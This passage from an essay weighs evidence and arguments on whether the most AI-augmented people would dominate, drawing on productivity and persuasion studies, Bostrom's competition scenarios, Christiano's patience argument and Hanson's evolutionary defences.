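Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort at the next step. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review, and the higher the number, the more easily code can replace review. In a simplified version with one step, output is

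Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where A is the amount of code, H is human effort and σ is the elasticity. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If human effort stays at 1 while the amount of code grows, output changes as follows.

| Amount of code | Output when σ = 0.25 | Output when σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited |

(When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of A × H.) At the lower elasticity, doubling the amount of code gives most of the benefit that unlimited code could give. The equal weights are an assumption, and better AI could also take over the later steps, which would raise the ceiling. As long as the ceiling holds, though, someone who can afford ten times as much AI as a rival gains very little from the extra AI. This is evidence of diminishing returns and against the feedback loop between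 money and intelligence that Hibbard predicted.

### Whether the person still improves the result

A person with AI can outperform people without it and still do worse than the AI would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

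Most of those experiments used AI that classifies or predicts. The successor study, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI. It includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, with little overlap with the earlier set, and finds the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), so the average assisted person outperformed about 70% of unassisted people. But they again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35).

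The shortfall is less certain than the gain, because fewer than one in ten of the comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Only peer-reviewed experiments qualified, so many of the systems tested are probably well behind those of late 2026.

How well people and AI perform together depends heavily on which is stronger. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both people alone and AI alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team's experiments show the same pattern with the set-up and the AI's accuracy held constant.

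| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. Overruling an AI helps only if the person is right more often than the AI in the cases where she overrules it. If participants overruled the AI on 20 of every 100 hotel reviews, they would have to correct 8 of its mistakes and introduce 12 of their own to lower its score from 73 to 69. Someone who knew only that the AI was better than she was at judging hotel reviews would have scored 73 by always agreeing with it.

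In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a chess match in which both sides could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, beating teams that included grandmasters. For some years this was the standard example of people and machines being better together. Chess programs have since become so much stronger than any human player that a person who overrules one is far more likely to make the move worse than to improve it. If other work follows the same course, augmented people will outperform both unaided people and unaided machines only for a time.

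Persuasion may already be near that end. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom discussed a political issue in writing with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above AI's average.

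AI was also more persuasive when money was at stake. Professional fundraisers and an AI system each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence per person compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI raised them by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters had eight hours to talk to it, read its instructions and see what it would have written in their place. Their messages became longer and contained more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness wasn't statistically significant. They wrote without AI help during the debates, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with it.

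If both sides of an election campaign used such systems, neither would gain much from them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, which can decide what positions it argues for. In that case, the companies selling augmentation would benefit most, rather than the most augmented people.

### How a person becomes the slow part of a pair

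The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. AI took less than a second to write 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and as slowly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared completely. What it had lost was mainly information, since the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. (Whether the claims were accurate made little difference to how persuasive they were.)

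Suppose a campaigner wants to approve everything an AI writes in her name. At 250 words a minute, she needs 70 seconds to read each reply, nearly as long as the debaters needed to write theirs. She still gets the longer messages and probably much of the persuasive power in any one conversation. But she can supervise only one or two conversations at a time, while a rival who lets an AI send messages without approval can have thousands going at once.

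The same thing happens in any job where a person checks what a machine produces. Suppose a report needs eight hours of writing and two of checking. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the job takes 2.8 hours instead of 10, so it is only about 3.6 times faster. Checking then takes about 70% of the time, up from 20%. Even if the writing took no time, the job would still take two hours.

The company in He and colleagues' study ran into this limit. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The company mostly solved the problem by having people check less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

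Code quality didn't visibly decline. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of repairs. These crude measures would miss a security flaw or a program that nobody understands any more. But a manager looking at them would see little reason to bring the human reviewers back, and a competitor that insisted on careful human review would fall behind on every number the company tracked.

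This makes it harder to say who the "most augmented" are. The person who gets the most from AI may be the one who interferes with it least. Past a certain point, such a person contributes so little that she is better described as an owner of machines than as an augmented human. Competition would then reward people for handing over control, although augmentation is usually pictured as growth in a person's own powers.

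A person can avoid being the bottleneck by doing a different part of the work instead of checking all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-machine pairs that divided a task did better than other pairs, relative both to the person alone and to whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for further experiments, because studies with a division of labour may also differ in other ways.

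A machine can't work out alone what a person wants. In Anthropic's trial, an agent guided only by a short interview bought one man the same snowboard he already owned. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents that consulted a user while they bargained earned 13.7% more on average across seven negotiation games. The gain vanished when the user was present but said nothing useful, and about half of it remained when agents consulted the user only at the start. If real people's input is as useful, a few minutes of instructions at the start could help a good deal and would hardly slow the machine down.

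### Short trials and removable tools

Most of these experiments measure an advantage over people without AI, and that advantage may not last once rivals adopt the same tool. Only the bargaining studies gave opponents different models, and in those studies the better model's advantage depended on the other side having a weaker one. In Project Deal, Opus sold items for an average of $24.18 to Haiku and $18.63 to another Opus.

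Most of the benefits also depend on keeping the tool. When the adults in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* did a later task without AI, those with less education kept part of their gain, but a sizeable gap between the groups returned. *Generative AI at Work* reports that support agents learned from their AI assistant and that their English became more fluent. *Verified, not generated* cites a study in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 had the opposite effect on students, because they could get answers without working through the problems. People may therefore be slightly more or slightly less able on their own after using AI, but far less able than they were while using it.

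The trials are much shorter than the decades over which a growth advantage turns into dominance. Anthropic's market was open for a week, and the Kenyan owners reported their profits for two months. The conversations in Hackenburg's political experiments lasted about 14 minutes. When the researchers asked the participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The software company's records cover 28 months, but for many developers they include less than a year of AI use.

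Very few of the studies measured wealth, and none measured power over collective decisions. The Kenyan experiment recorded profits and found no average gain. A salaried developer who doubles her output speeds up the growth of her employer's product, which may or may not lead to a raise. She also doesn't own the tools that made her productive. Her company dropped one of its two AI coding tools in February 2026 and could drop the other at any time. If she left, she would keep her practice at directing AI, but a new employer could give the same software to everyone else on its staff. Her children would have to learn to use whatever replaced that software.

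## What competition could remove from augmented minds

The software company that He and colleagues studied got more code from its developers partly by having people check less of it. If competition similarly rewarded people for handing over the rest of their thinking, the winners could lose much of what makes winning worthwhile. Bostrom's 2004 essay describes two such scenarios, one in which nobody conscious is left and another in which the survivors are conscious but do nothing except work.

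### Outsourced minds and joyless work

In the outsourcing scenario, engineers learn to isolate particular mental abilities of uploads as modules and to connect modules from different minds. An upload finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to do its own accounts. Later it rents a module that puts its thoughts into words, and eventually one that reads its goals and manages its life accordingly. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, which puts every mind under pressure to adopt it. Uploads that prefer to do things for themselves gradually lose out to those that don't. Eventually there may be only modules trading with one another, none of them conscious.

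Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so he doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans. The catastrophe, in his view, would be a very rich and clever society with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. He compares its members to corporations and states, which are complex and powerful but which most people don't believe can feel anything. People value a corporation for what it does for them and close it without regret when it stops doing it, but in the outsourcing scenario the corporations carry on without the people.

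The joyless-work scenario could happen even if everyone stayed conscious. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenthood for their own sake, an inclination that evolved because these activities helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Under new conditions, the most successful minds might be those that work nonstop at something dull, such as "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

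Both scenarios depend on the same argument.

1. Consciousness, or the activities people value for their own sake, may use time and resources that a competitor could put to work.
2. Once technology permits very different kinds of mind, those that do without them may be more productive or multiply faster.
3. At least some minds will do without them.
4. If nobody intervenes, the more productive and faster-multiplying minds will gain a growing share of population and wealth.
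5. So minds that keep consciousness and these activities will dwindle or disappear.

Bostrom calls the minds that keep these things eudaemonic agents. He doesn't claim to know that they would be less efficient, but sees no strong reason to think otherwise. He is much more confident that some minds would give these things up. He thinks at least some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make many copies, and happily forgo leisure if doing so helped them multiply.

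Even a tiny inefficiency could matter among uploads. Suppose that eudaemonic uploads start out as numerous as their rivals and that both kinds copy themselves every week, but the eudaemonic ones make 1% fewer copies because they spend a little time on music. After 69 weeks they would be half as numerous as their rivals, and after about nine years there would be one for every hundred rivals. If people with implants had 1% fewer children than others in each generation, their numbers relative to others would take about 2,000 years to halve.

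The eudaemonic uploads might keep growing in number even as their share of the population shrank. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because their rivals would use up matter, space and sunlight that could have supported better lives. That judgement depends on how much weight one gives to lives that never come to exist. Someone who cares only about existing people would find the extinction of eudaemonic agents far worse than their decline to a small share.

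Bostrom argues that evolution's record of producing minds, language and art is weak evidence that it will keep producing such things. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone can think about evolution. Everyone who does think about it will live on one of the lucky planets and will see a long history of progress. Even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, whatever made minds like ours useful in the past may not make them useful among uploads.

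### The constraints that kept human nature stable

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala (2012) gives a more general reason to expect that conditions will change. Sotala argues that various constraints keep humans in a narrow region of the space of possible minds. People cannot copy themselves, merge with a friend or delete their need for company. Given those limits, it is advantageous to be roughly the kind of creature that people are. If technology removed a limit, new kinds of mind would become possible, and some might outcompete people who stayed as they were.

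His model is a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a dish with everything it needed to copy itself. He moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, then repeated the process with each new batch. In nature the virus also has to make a protein coat, but in the dish only copying speed mattered, and strands without the genes they no longer needed copied faster. According to Sotala, the RNA shrank from 4,500 units to 220 in 74 generations.

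Spiegelman's experiment shows how quickly selection can remove what has become useless. It is a poor guide to how much of a mind would become useless, because Spiegelman did everything for the RNA except copy it. Minds in an economy would still have to support themselves, which takes a wide range of abilities. They might lose the features that no longer help them do that.

Sotala lists six constraints that technology could remove. They differ greatly in whether removing them requires uploads.

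| Constraint | Could implants or AI assistants remove it? |
|---|---|
| People don't know the best way to get what they want, or lack the willpower to do it | Partly, through good advice and reminders |
| Each person has a separate mind | Only with implants far beyond any that exist, which would have to carry thoughts between brains |
| People can't change their desires at will | Possibly, if an implant could safely alter motivation |
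| Nobody can build AI much more intelligent than people | The question doesn't arise, since this needs neither implants nor uploads |
| People have to do their own thinking | Partly, though the brain stays |
| Nobody can copy the best workers | No, only uploading would |

Sotala accepts that a mind might still be recognisably human after losing one of these constraints, but worries about the loss of several. Some of the losses, however, would work against each other. If people could change their desires, he expects many to make themselves a little happier, then a little happier again, until they did little but feel content. Temptation would have cost them much of their human nature, and they would then be at a disadvantage in competition, because people who are always satisfied have little reason to earn or build anything. Restricting competition would therefore address the loss of traits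 that put people at a disadvantage, but not the loss of traits that people choose to give up.

### Which dangers need uploads

People with implants or AI assistants can outsource a lot of thinking, but they can't follow the outsourcing scenario to its end. An upload that stops using its own language module can delete it and save the computing power needed to run it. A woman who lets an AI write all her letters still has the parts of her brain that used to write them, and they use the same amount of energy. Being unconscious wouldn't make her more efficient. At worst, she becomes so dependent on her assistant that it makes most of her decisions while she watches.

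That would still be a serious loss if she valued making up her own mind. Sotala's worry about people who become too powerful for themselves fits her case better than Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. If her assistant always recommended the best way to get what she wanted, and she always took its advice, she would have little left to decide. But she could stop taking the advice, unlike an upload that had deleted its judgement.

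Joyless work is a more immediate danger because people are already capable of it. An implant that reduced the need for sleep could lead employers to expect longer hours, and people whose implants quickly become outdated would have a reason to work throughout the short peak that Sparrow predicts for them. Biology sets some limits, since people with bodies get tired and lonely, and those who earn more often use the money to work less or live better. Bostrom's version is more extreme because uploads could change those dispositions or copy the few individuals who never had them.

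### Whether efficient minds would be conscious

Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, so we can't say what competition would do to consciousness. If consciousness comes with any mind that can plan, learn and act in many situations, competition can't remove it without making minds less capable, and outsourcing would at worst lead to strange new conscious minds. If it depends on how human brains happen to be organised, it could disappear when uploads reorganised themselves, even if nobody intended that. If it is an extra process that uses computing power, efficient minds would drop it for the same reason that Spiegelman's RNA dropped its surplus genes.

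Evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness is useful or comes with something useful. But Bostrom points out that human-type minds may be the best design only within the limits of neurons. Brains can't copy a module or send large amounts of data to one another. For minds that could do both, a completely different design might work better, and human-like minds might have no niche.

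Bostrom also mentions a reason why the outsourcing might stop short. A maths module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the module that makes the decisions. In that case, the most efficient unit could be about as large and varied as a human mind. He refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote about the size of firms in 1937. Companies do some jobs themselves because finding, instructing and checking an outside supplier would cost more than it saved. An upload might likewise keep any ability it used constantly or that relied on private knowledge. But this would preserve only integrated minds, which aren't necessarily conscious.

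The weak point of the joyless-work scenario is its assumption that drudgery would be joyless. If engineers could alter desires, they could make workers love drudgery. A contented worker would probably do the job at least as well as a bored one and would need less supervision. The result would be a world of conscious minds with a single, trivial enthusiasm, which would be a great loss of variety but would not be misery. Even this outcome isn't guaranteed, because fear might motivate minds just as well.

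### Art and play as costly signals

People spend a lot of effort on things with no obvious practical use, such as dancing, joking and writing poems. An evolutionary explanation is that these are costly signals, which are hard to fake because only individuals with some hidden quality can produce them. A peacock's tail, for example, is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry. If future minds also needed to show one another how capable they were, art and play might survive even if they looked inefficient.

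Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, uploads might have ways to prove themselves that take fewer resources. Lenders already check applicants' bank statements rather than judging them by their expensive watches, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it could do. Third, many costly signals aren't worth preserving. At potlatch ceremonies, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying great quantities of their own wealth.

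His point about mates is the least convincing, since by his own account displays also show status, the quality of one's allies and readiness to fight, which would all still matter to uploads. His point about auditors is stronger, but a mind with secrets, or with a valuable skill that others could copy, might refuse inspection. A composer applying for work could play something instead. Some abilities are also easier to demonstrate than to certify, as when someone shows wit by telling a good joke.

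Even if signalling preserved art, it might not preserve the enjoyment of art. A signal only has to convince its audience, so an unconscious system could write symphonies for other unconscious systems to evaluate. Signalling would preserve consciousness only if consciousness were necessary for producing the display, or were itself the quality that others wanted to verify.

Some valuable things might survive because they are useful. According to *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025), people with almost any goal would pursue knowledge and feats of engineering, which may also be good in themselves. But people who want something only as a means usually produce less of it. In the essay's example, someone who reads to be well informed will own far fewer books than someone who loves owning them. Competition would favour research that gave an advantage, but not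 a mathematician's curiosity about a theorem with no use.

### Why caring about the future may not be a handicap

The most direct challenge to Bostrom's argument is that minds with good values can compete as hard as anyone else. In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) gives the example of two people, one who wants to fill the universe with happy people and one who wants to fill it with copies of himself. It would be foolish for the altruist to start making people happy immediately while her rival took over everything. She has the same reasons as he does to survive, defend herself and gather resources, or to join with others to stop his expansion. If both plan equally well, there is no reason for selection to favour his values over hers.

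Christiano gives two reasons why evolution seems to have favoured self-interest in the past. Animals act on drives such as hunger and lust instead of planning towards a distant goal, so only those whose drives happened to make them multiply left many descendants. Humans plan better, but their children are very imperfect copies who form their own values. A foundation has a similar problem because it can grow only by hiring people, whose views slowly replace its founder's. Machines that planned well and could pass on their values intact would avoid both problems.

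On this view, selection favours patience. Patient investors end up with most of the wealth, and Blume and Easley proved a similar result for traders who differ only in how much they discount the future. People who care about the future may also have more children to influence it, or work towards political changes that will last a century. Christiano expects the people today who care about what happens in a thousand years to have the most influence over the world then. He also thinks people's wishes for the distant future are mostly generous and fairly similar. He guesses that a world built on humanity's long-term preferences would be worse by his standards than one built on his own values, perhaps by a factor of 10 but probably not 1,000.

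Suppose three groups each start with a wealth of 1 and earn 5% a year. The first spends a fifth of its income on art and invests the rest, so its wealth grows by 4% a year. The second also loves art but defers spending on it for a century, investing everything until then. The third has no interest in art and wants only to grow.

| Group | Wealth after 100 years | Already spent on art | Total for art if it then spends everything |
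|---|---|---|---|
| Spends a fifth of its income on art | 51 | 12 | 63 |
| Defers all spending on art | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Wants only to grow | 132 | 0 | 0 |

If its members don't mind when the art appears, the deferring group gets about twice as much art as the group that spent along the way. It also stays exactly as wealthy as the group that wants only to grow, so competition favors neither of them during those hundred years. Bostrom's prediction holds for the group that spends a fixed fraction. If that group never changed its policy, it would have less than a hundredth of the deferring group's wealth after 500 years.

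The same reasoning applies to settlers in space. Suppose two civilisations send out machines that build more machines wherever they land. One wants only to spread, while the other eventually wants to fill its territory with good lives. The second civilisation's machines need an additional instruction, but they already carry enormous amounts of data for navigation and construction. If the instruction slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years, which is negligible compared with delays from accidents along the way. This small handicap would eventually be decisive if reachable resources were unlimited, but the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. The race therefore has an end, after which the second civilisation can safely turn to what it values.

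### What deferral costs

The machine example works because a machine can store an instruction for billions of years using almost no resources. People also have to live by their values, and a woman who puts off friendship and parenthood for a century will die before she gets to either. Deferral suits someone who wants good lives to exist in the future, whoever leads them, but it doesn't help people who want a good life of their own. While the deferring group is saving, its members live just as they would in the joyless-work scenario. Bostrom expects that societies that foresee a losing struggle may similarly cut back on what they value long before any rival overtakes them.

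Deferral also works only if the group can eventually stop saving. Once the deferring group spends its income, it starts to fall behind the group that wants only to grow. This does it no harm if the law protects its property, and it can enjoy its 132 indefinitely. But if stronger groups can take what they want, it has to keep up with them and can never start spending. The settlers can stop saving once no unclaimed galaxies are within reach, but an economy on Earth may have no such stopping point.

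The deferring group may also stop caring about the art it was saving for. Suppose that each year 1% of its wealth passes to successors who don't care about art, and none passes back. After a century the people who still love art have 48 instead of 132. If the group that spends along the way loses wealth at the same rate, it has only about 24 in total for art, so deferring is still the better way to pay for art. But the deferring group now falls behind the group that wants only to grow, which has 132 if it keeps its values.

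Values might well drift mainly in one direction, toward treating expansion as an end in itself. Christiano himself observes that organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values. A group that promoted its most diligent savers for a century would probably come to admire saving.

Perfect copying wouldn't entirely prevent this. Bostrom agrees that error-correcting codes could make accidental changes in digital minds extremely rare, but he is much less certain that anyone could predict how a mind's values would change as it learned, gained new abilities or combined its modules with those of others. A mind that stopped developing to avoid these changes would struggle to keep up with rivals that went on learning.

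A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that minds able to plan far ahead and keep their values stable might be too inefficient to compete with the other designs people could build by then. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, for example by killing everyone else. He was more than 50% but less than 90% confident that humanity would get through the transition with its values intact.

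Christiano's argument also doesn't guarantee by itself that consciousness will survive. He acknowledges that if people pursued only their own interests, the future could consist mostly of automated systems that experience nothing, or of minds that crave survival but feel no joy, and that neither population would have a selfish reason to change. He relies on altruists to create good lives deliberately, and estimates that they would create most of the value in the world even with only 1% of its resources. His optimism is therefore about who will have influence, and he agrees with Bostrom that competition alone doesn't tend to make minds happy.

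### Patient people with other values

If competition favors patient people, the future depends on what they want. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) uses "longtermists" for everyone who cares strongly about the future and points out that this includes fanatics. Religious extremists and ethnic supremacists, for example, would probably take opportunities to shape the world to fit their vision of how it should be.

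Crawford models the competition with the replicator equation, in which a group's share of the population grows at the group's own growth rate minus the average. If longtermists with good values start at 1% of the population and everyone else cares only about the short term, an advantage of 0.5 in the growth rate takes the longtermists to 60% in ten years. Crawford then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2% but have a growth rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the well-meaning longtermists and 1 for the rest. The well-meaning group rises to just over 20% and then declines. According to the equation, it peaks after just over eight years, when fanatics make up half of the population.

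Crawford chose these rates to show what could happen and admits that no fanatical group is likely to grow faster forever. In another version, ten fanatical groups take turns growing quickly while the other nine shrink. The well-meaning longtermists grow steadily and can outnumber every one of them, even though some fanatical group is always growing faster. This result depends on no group's surge becoming permanent.

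Even patient people with good values won't necessarily act on them. Crawford argues that those who take the future seriously are also more aware of how badly a drastic plan could go and how mistaken their own values might be, so they hesitate. Someone with only short-term aims can reshape institutions for her own benefit and affect later generations without considering them. Better judgement and a willingness to cooperate might compensate for this caution. Crawford doesn't predict that the fanatics will win, and concludes only that nobody can put a reliable probability on the outcome.

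Some goals may also be easier to pursue than others. *Why might the future be good?* assumes that an altruist can do whatever her rival does to gain influence. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, an online comment on a later form of that assumption, suggests that AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals that are easy to check, and that people are easier to get to cooperate on simple goals. It is much harder to establish whether a billion digital minds are leading good lives than to count copies or money, so an altruist who delegates the work to machines has more reason to worry that the machines are doing something else. This handicap could be far greater than that of having to store one more instruction.

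Forethought accepts that patient people may gain ground, and that altruists may be among them because they save more in order to help others later, but notes that a patient person may simply want a very long and luxurious life. Patience may also have too little time to make a difference if people make the most important decisions soon and those decisions last. In the art example, the deferring group needed 72 years to become twice as rich as the group that spent along the way. If a permanent settlement had been reached after ten years, the two groups would have been almost equally rich.

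The deferring group must also be willing to spend its wealth on what it claims to value. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some may be saving to give more later, as Christiano's argument would recommend. But the figure is a reason to doubt that very rich people will become altruistic without a further push, simply because they run out of useful things to buy for themselves. Future technology could also give them many more ways to spend money on themselves.

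Trade could help where altruists remain a minority. If most people were largely indifferent to digital minds, a small group that cared could pay the others to treat those minds better, perhaps at little cost. In the outsourcing scenario, the group could pay for conscious modules where unconscious ones would be slightly cheaper. But Forethought warns that the same concern makes people vulnerable to extortion. Someone who knows that a buyer will pay to prevent suffering can threaten to create more of it, and people with good values may be the least willing to make threats in return.

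## Whether dominance by the most augmented is desirable

The most augmented people might come to dominate and still love their children, tell jokes, listen to music and keep everything else that competition threatens to remove. It would remain an open question whether anyone else should welcome their dominance. One quick answer is that winning proves they are better.

### Winning and being better

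Versions of this answer predate computers. The philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", looked to evolution for a standard of right conduct. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, replied in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. He added that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do, so knowing how people's impulses evolved doesn't tell them which to act on.

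In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "better" can't simply mean "more evolved". If it did, asking whether a more evolved creature is better would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, yet people can argue about it without misunderstanding either term. Moore called the mistake of defining good as some natural property the "naturalistic fallacy". His argument allows that winners may in fact always be good, but anyone who thinks so needs evidence besides their having won.

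Bostrom argues that being fitter does not make the winners of a competition better. If a plague killed every mammal, the pathogens would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be a good thing. He thinks few people would openly defend the inference from fitness to worth, but that it may survive as deference to the "natural order" or a belief that might makes right. He also points out that laws and institutions partly determine who is fit. If a country shortened its patents or taxed inheritance more heavily, different people would get ahead, even though nobody's character or abilities had changed.

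Winning can still be evidence of a good quality when the contest rewards that quality. If patients choose an augmented surgeon because fewer of her patients die, her success is evidence of better care. If an investor gets rich because his software bargains better than other people's, his gain is largely their loss. In Blume and Easley's model markets, thrifty people can end up with all the wealth even though others are more able. Whether dominance is desirable therefore depends on how people achieved it and what they do with it.

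### The liberal and transhumanist defences

The liberal defence starts from the principle, stated by Hibbard, that people may use technologies unless they harm or endanger others. To justify dominance, it also needs the premise that whatever results from permissible choices is acceptable. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His example starts with any distribution of wealth that seems fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The spectators paid willingly and everyone else still has what they had before, so Nozick sees no ground for complaint. An augmented architect who grew rich because clients loved her buildings could defend her wealth in the same way.

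Clients' willingness to pay an augmented person could justify her owning a great deal, but it doesn't give her authority over people who never hired her. Dominance includes decisive influence over collective decisions, and nobody in Nozick's example gives Chamberlain power over the law. Other people may also lose what they had. If someone loses her livelihood because she refuses implants that others have accepted, she is worse off without having agreed to anything.

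Hibbard doesn't think the liberal permission extends to unlimited changes to the mind. In his 2008 paper, he compares allowing such changes to giving people total freedom to experiment with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and calls the technologies of mind and life "ultimately much more dangerous". The comparison is strained for implants in general, since one implant may harm nobody while one bomb can destroy a city, but it works better for very large differences in intelligence.

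He is nevertheless enthusiastic about the benefits, and his case for them illustrates the transhumanist defence that more capable lives can be better lives. He regards augmentation as an extension of people's existing efforts to exercise, study and find easier ways to work. With the right rules, he expects people to stay healthy, know many more people, understand the world far more deeply and have the company of new minds that make better music and tell funnier jokes. The general claim is plausible, since learning to read gives people access to novels and letters, and augmentation might similarly open up experiences that nobody can yet imagine.

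This is a reason to want augmentation, but not a reason to want the augmented to dominate. A woman can enjoy her perfect memory without owning most of the country. A transhumanist could defend dominance by arguing that resources do more good in the hands of people who can enjoy them more. Nozick described an extreme case, the "utility monster", as an objection to maximising total happiness. The monster gets so much more happiness out of everything than other people do that, if only total happiness mattered, they should sacrifice everything to it. Anyone who accepts that conclusion has a reason to favour augmented people who resemble the monster, but most people would sooner reject the principle. The other possible argument is that more capable people would govern better, which raises the problem of domination by benevolent superiors.

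### Hanson's defence of what selection produces

The economist Robin Hanson defends accepting what evolution produces without claiming that the winners are better. He writes mostly about AI and distant descendants, so his arguments need some adjustment to apply to people with implants.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) predicts that after enough further evolution our descendants will consciously value having more descendants, in place of the jumble of habits and desires that people have now. He expects this under almost any government. If a world democracy decided who could reproduce, for example, selection would favour people who were good at gaining influence over it. He calls the prediction one of the most disturbing he knows. He sees no way to avoid this outcome except to stop or nearly stop evolution, which would require a powerful government over the whole of civilisation and could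 lead to slow decay. He doesn't think avoiding the outcome justifies those drawbacks.

Hanson thus argues that stopping evolution would be worse than accepting it, but he says little about steering it. His example suggests that steering could matter, because people who succeed by pleasing voters would probably live quite differently from people who succeed by pleasing a dictator, even if both ultimately wanted descendants. In a note added to the post, he grants that some stable arrangements might make reproduction serve other values as well, though he thinks they could be hard to maintain.

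Hanson also argues that people shouldn't fear successors merely for being strange. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he writes that evolved creatures tend to be wary of even similar rivals who live alongside them, but to indulge even very different descendants. He counts AI systems as descendants because they inherit human culture. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he compares hostility to them with a ban on leaving Earth for fear that people in space would one day outnumber those who stayed. He argues that the people in space can't be rivals because they don't exist yet, and that some of them will be the descendants of people now alive.

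Augmented people would inherit human genes as well as human culture, so they would be descendants in a much more ordinary sense than AI. But they would also be rivals, because unaugmented people would be alive at the same time and competing for the same jobs. Hanson allows that once both groups exist, it might make sense for people on Earth to promote their own side. He also allows some hostility beforehand from people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space, as a family that intends to refuse implants might. By his reasoning, the people with the most reason to indulge the augmented are those who expect their own children to be among them.

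Hanson calls it a "huge evolutionary mistake" to fight one's descendants because they are strange. It is a mistake for someone who wants to spread his own traits. A reader's comment on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* objects that Hanson hasn't explained why people should *care* about AI descendants, whatever the correct definition of the word. The argument about augmented people has the same gap. A grandmother may love her augmented grandchildren for who they are, but their fitness gives her no extra reason to love them.

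Hanson's *Neo Social Darwinism* formally treats evolution as a guide to means. Anyone who wants something to flourish long after their death has to promote things that will last, and natural selection is the main theory of what lasts. Hanson replies that the charge of a naturalistic fallacy counts no more against his view than against any other specific claim about what has moral value. That is a fair answer to Moore, whose argument would also count against defining good as pleasure, but it doesn't answer Huxley, whose example of lichens surviving as the fittest in a colder climate suggests that fitness isn't a plausible candidate for what is good.

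Hanson argues that his approach doesn't obviously recommend war, racism or genocide, since these invite retaliation and destroy potential allies, but he can't guarantee that it never will. He expects people who use it to start treating evolutionary success as an end in itself, because people are bad at telling important means from ultimate goals. Someone who values friendship should therefore use the approach carefully. It might help friendship survive, but if friendless competitors won anyway, their victory would still be a loss by her original standard.

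### Unequal standing after the end of rough equality

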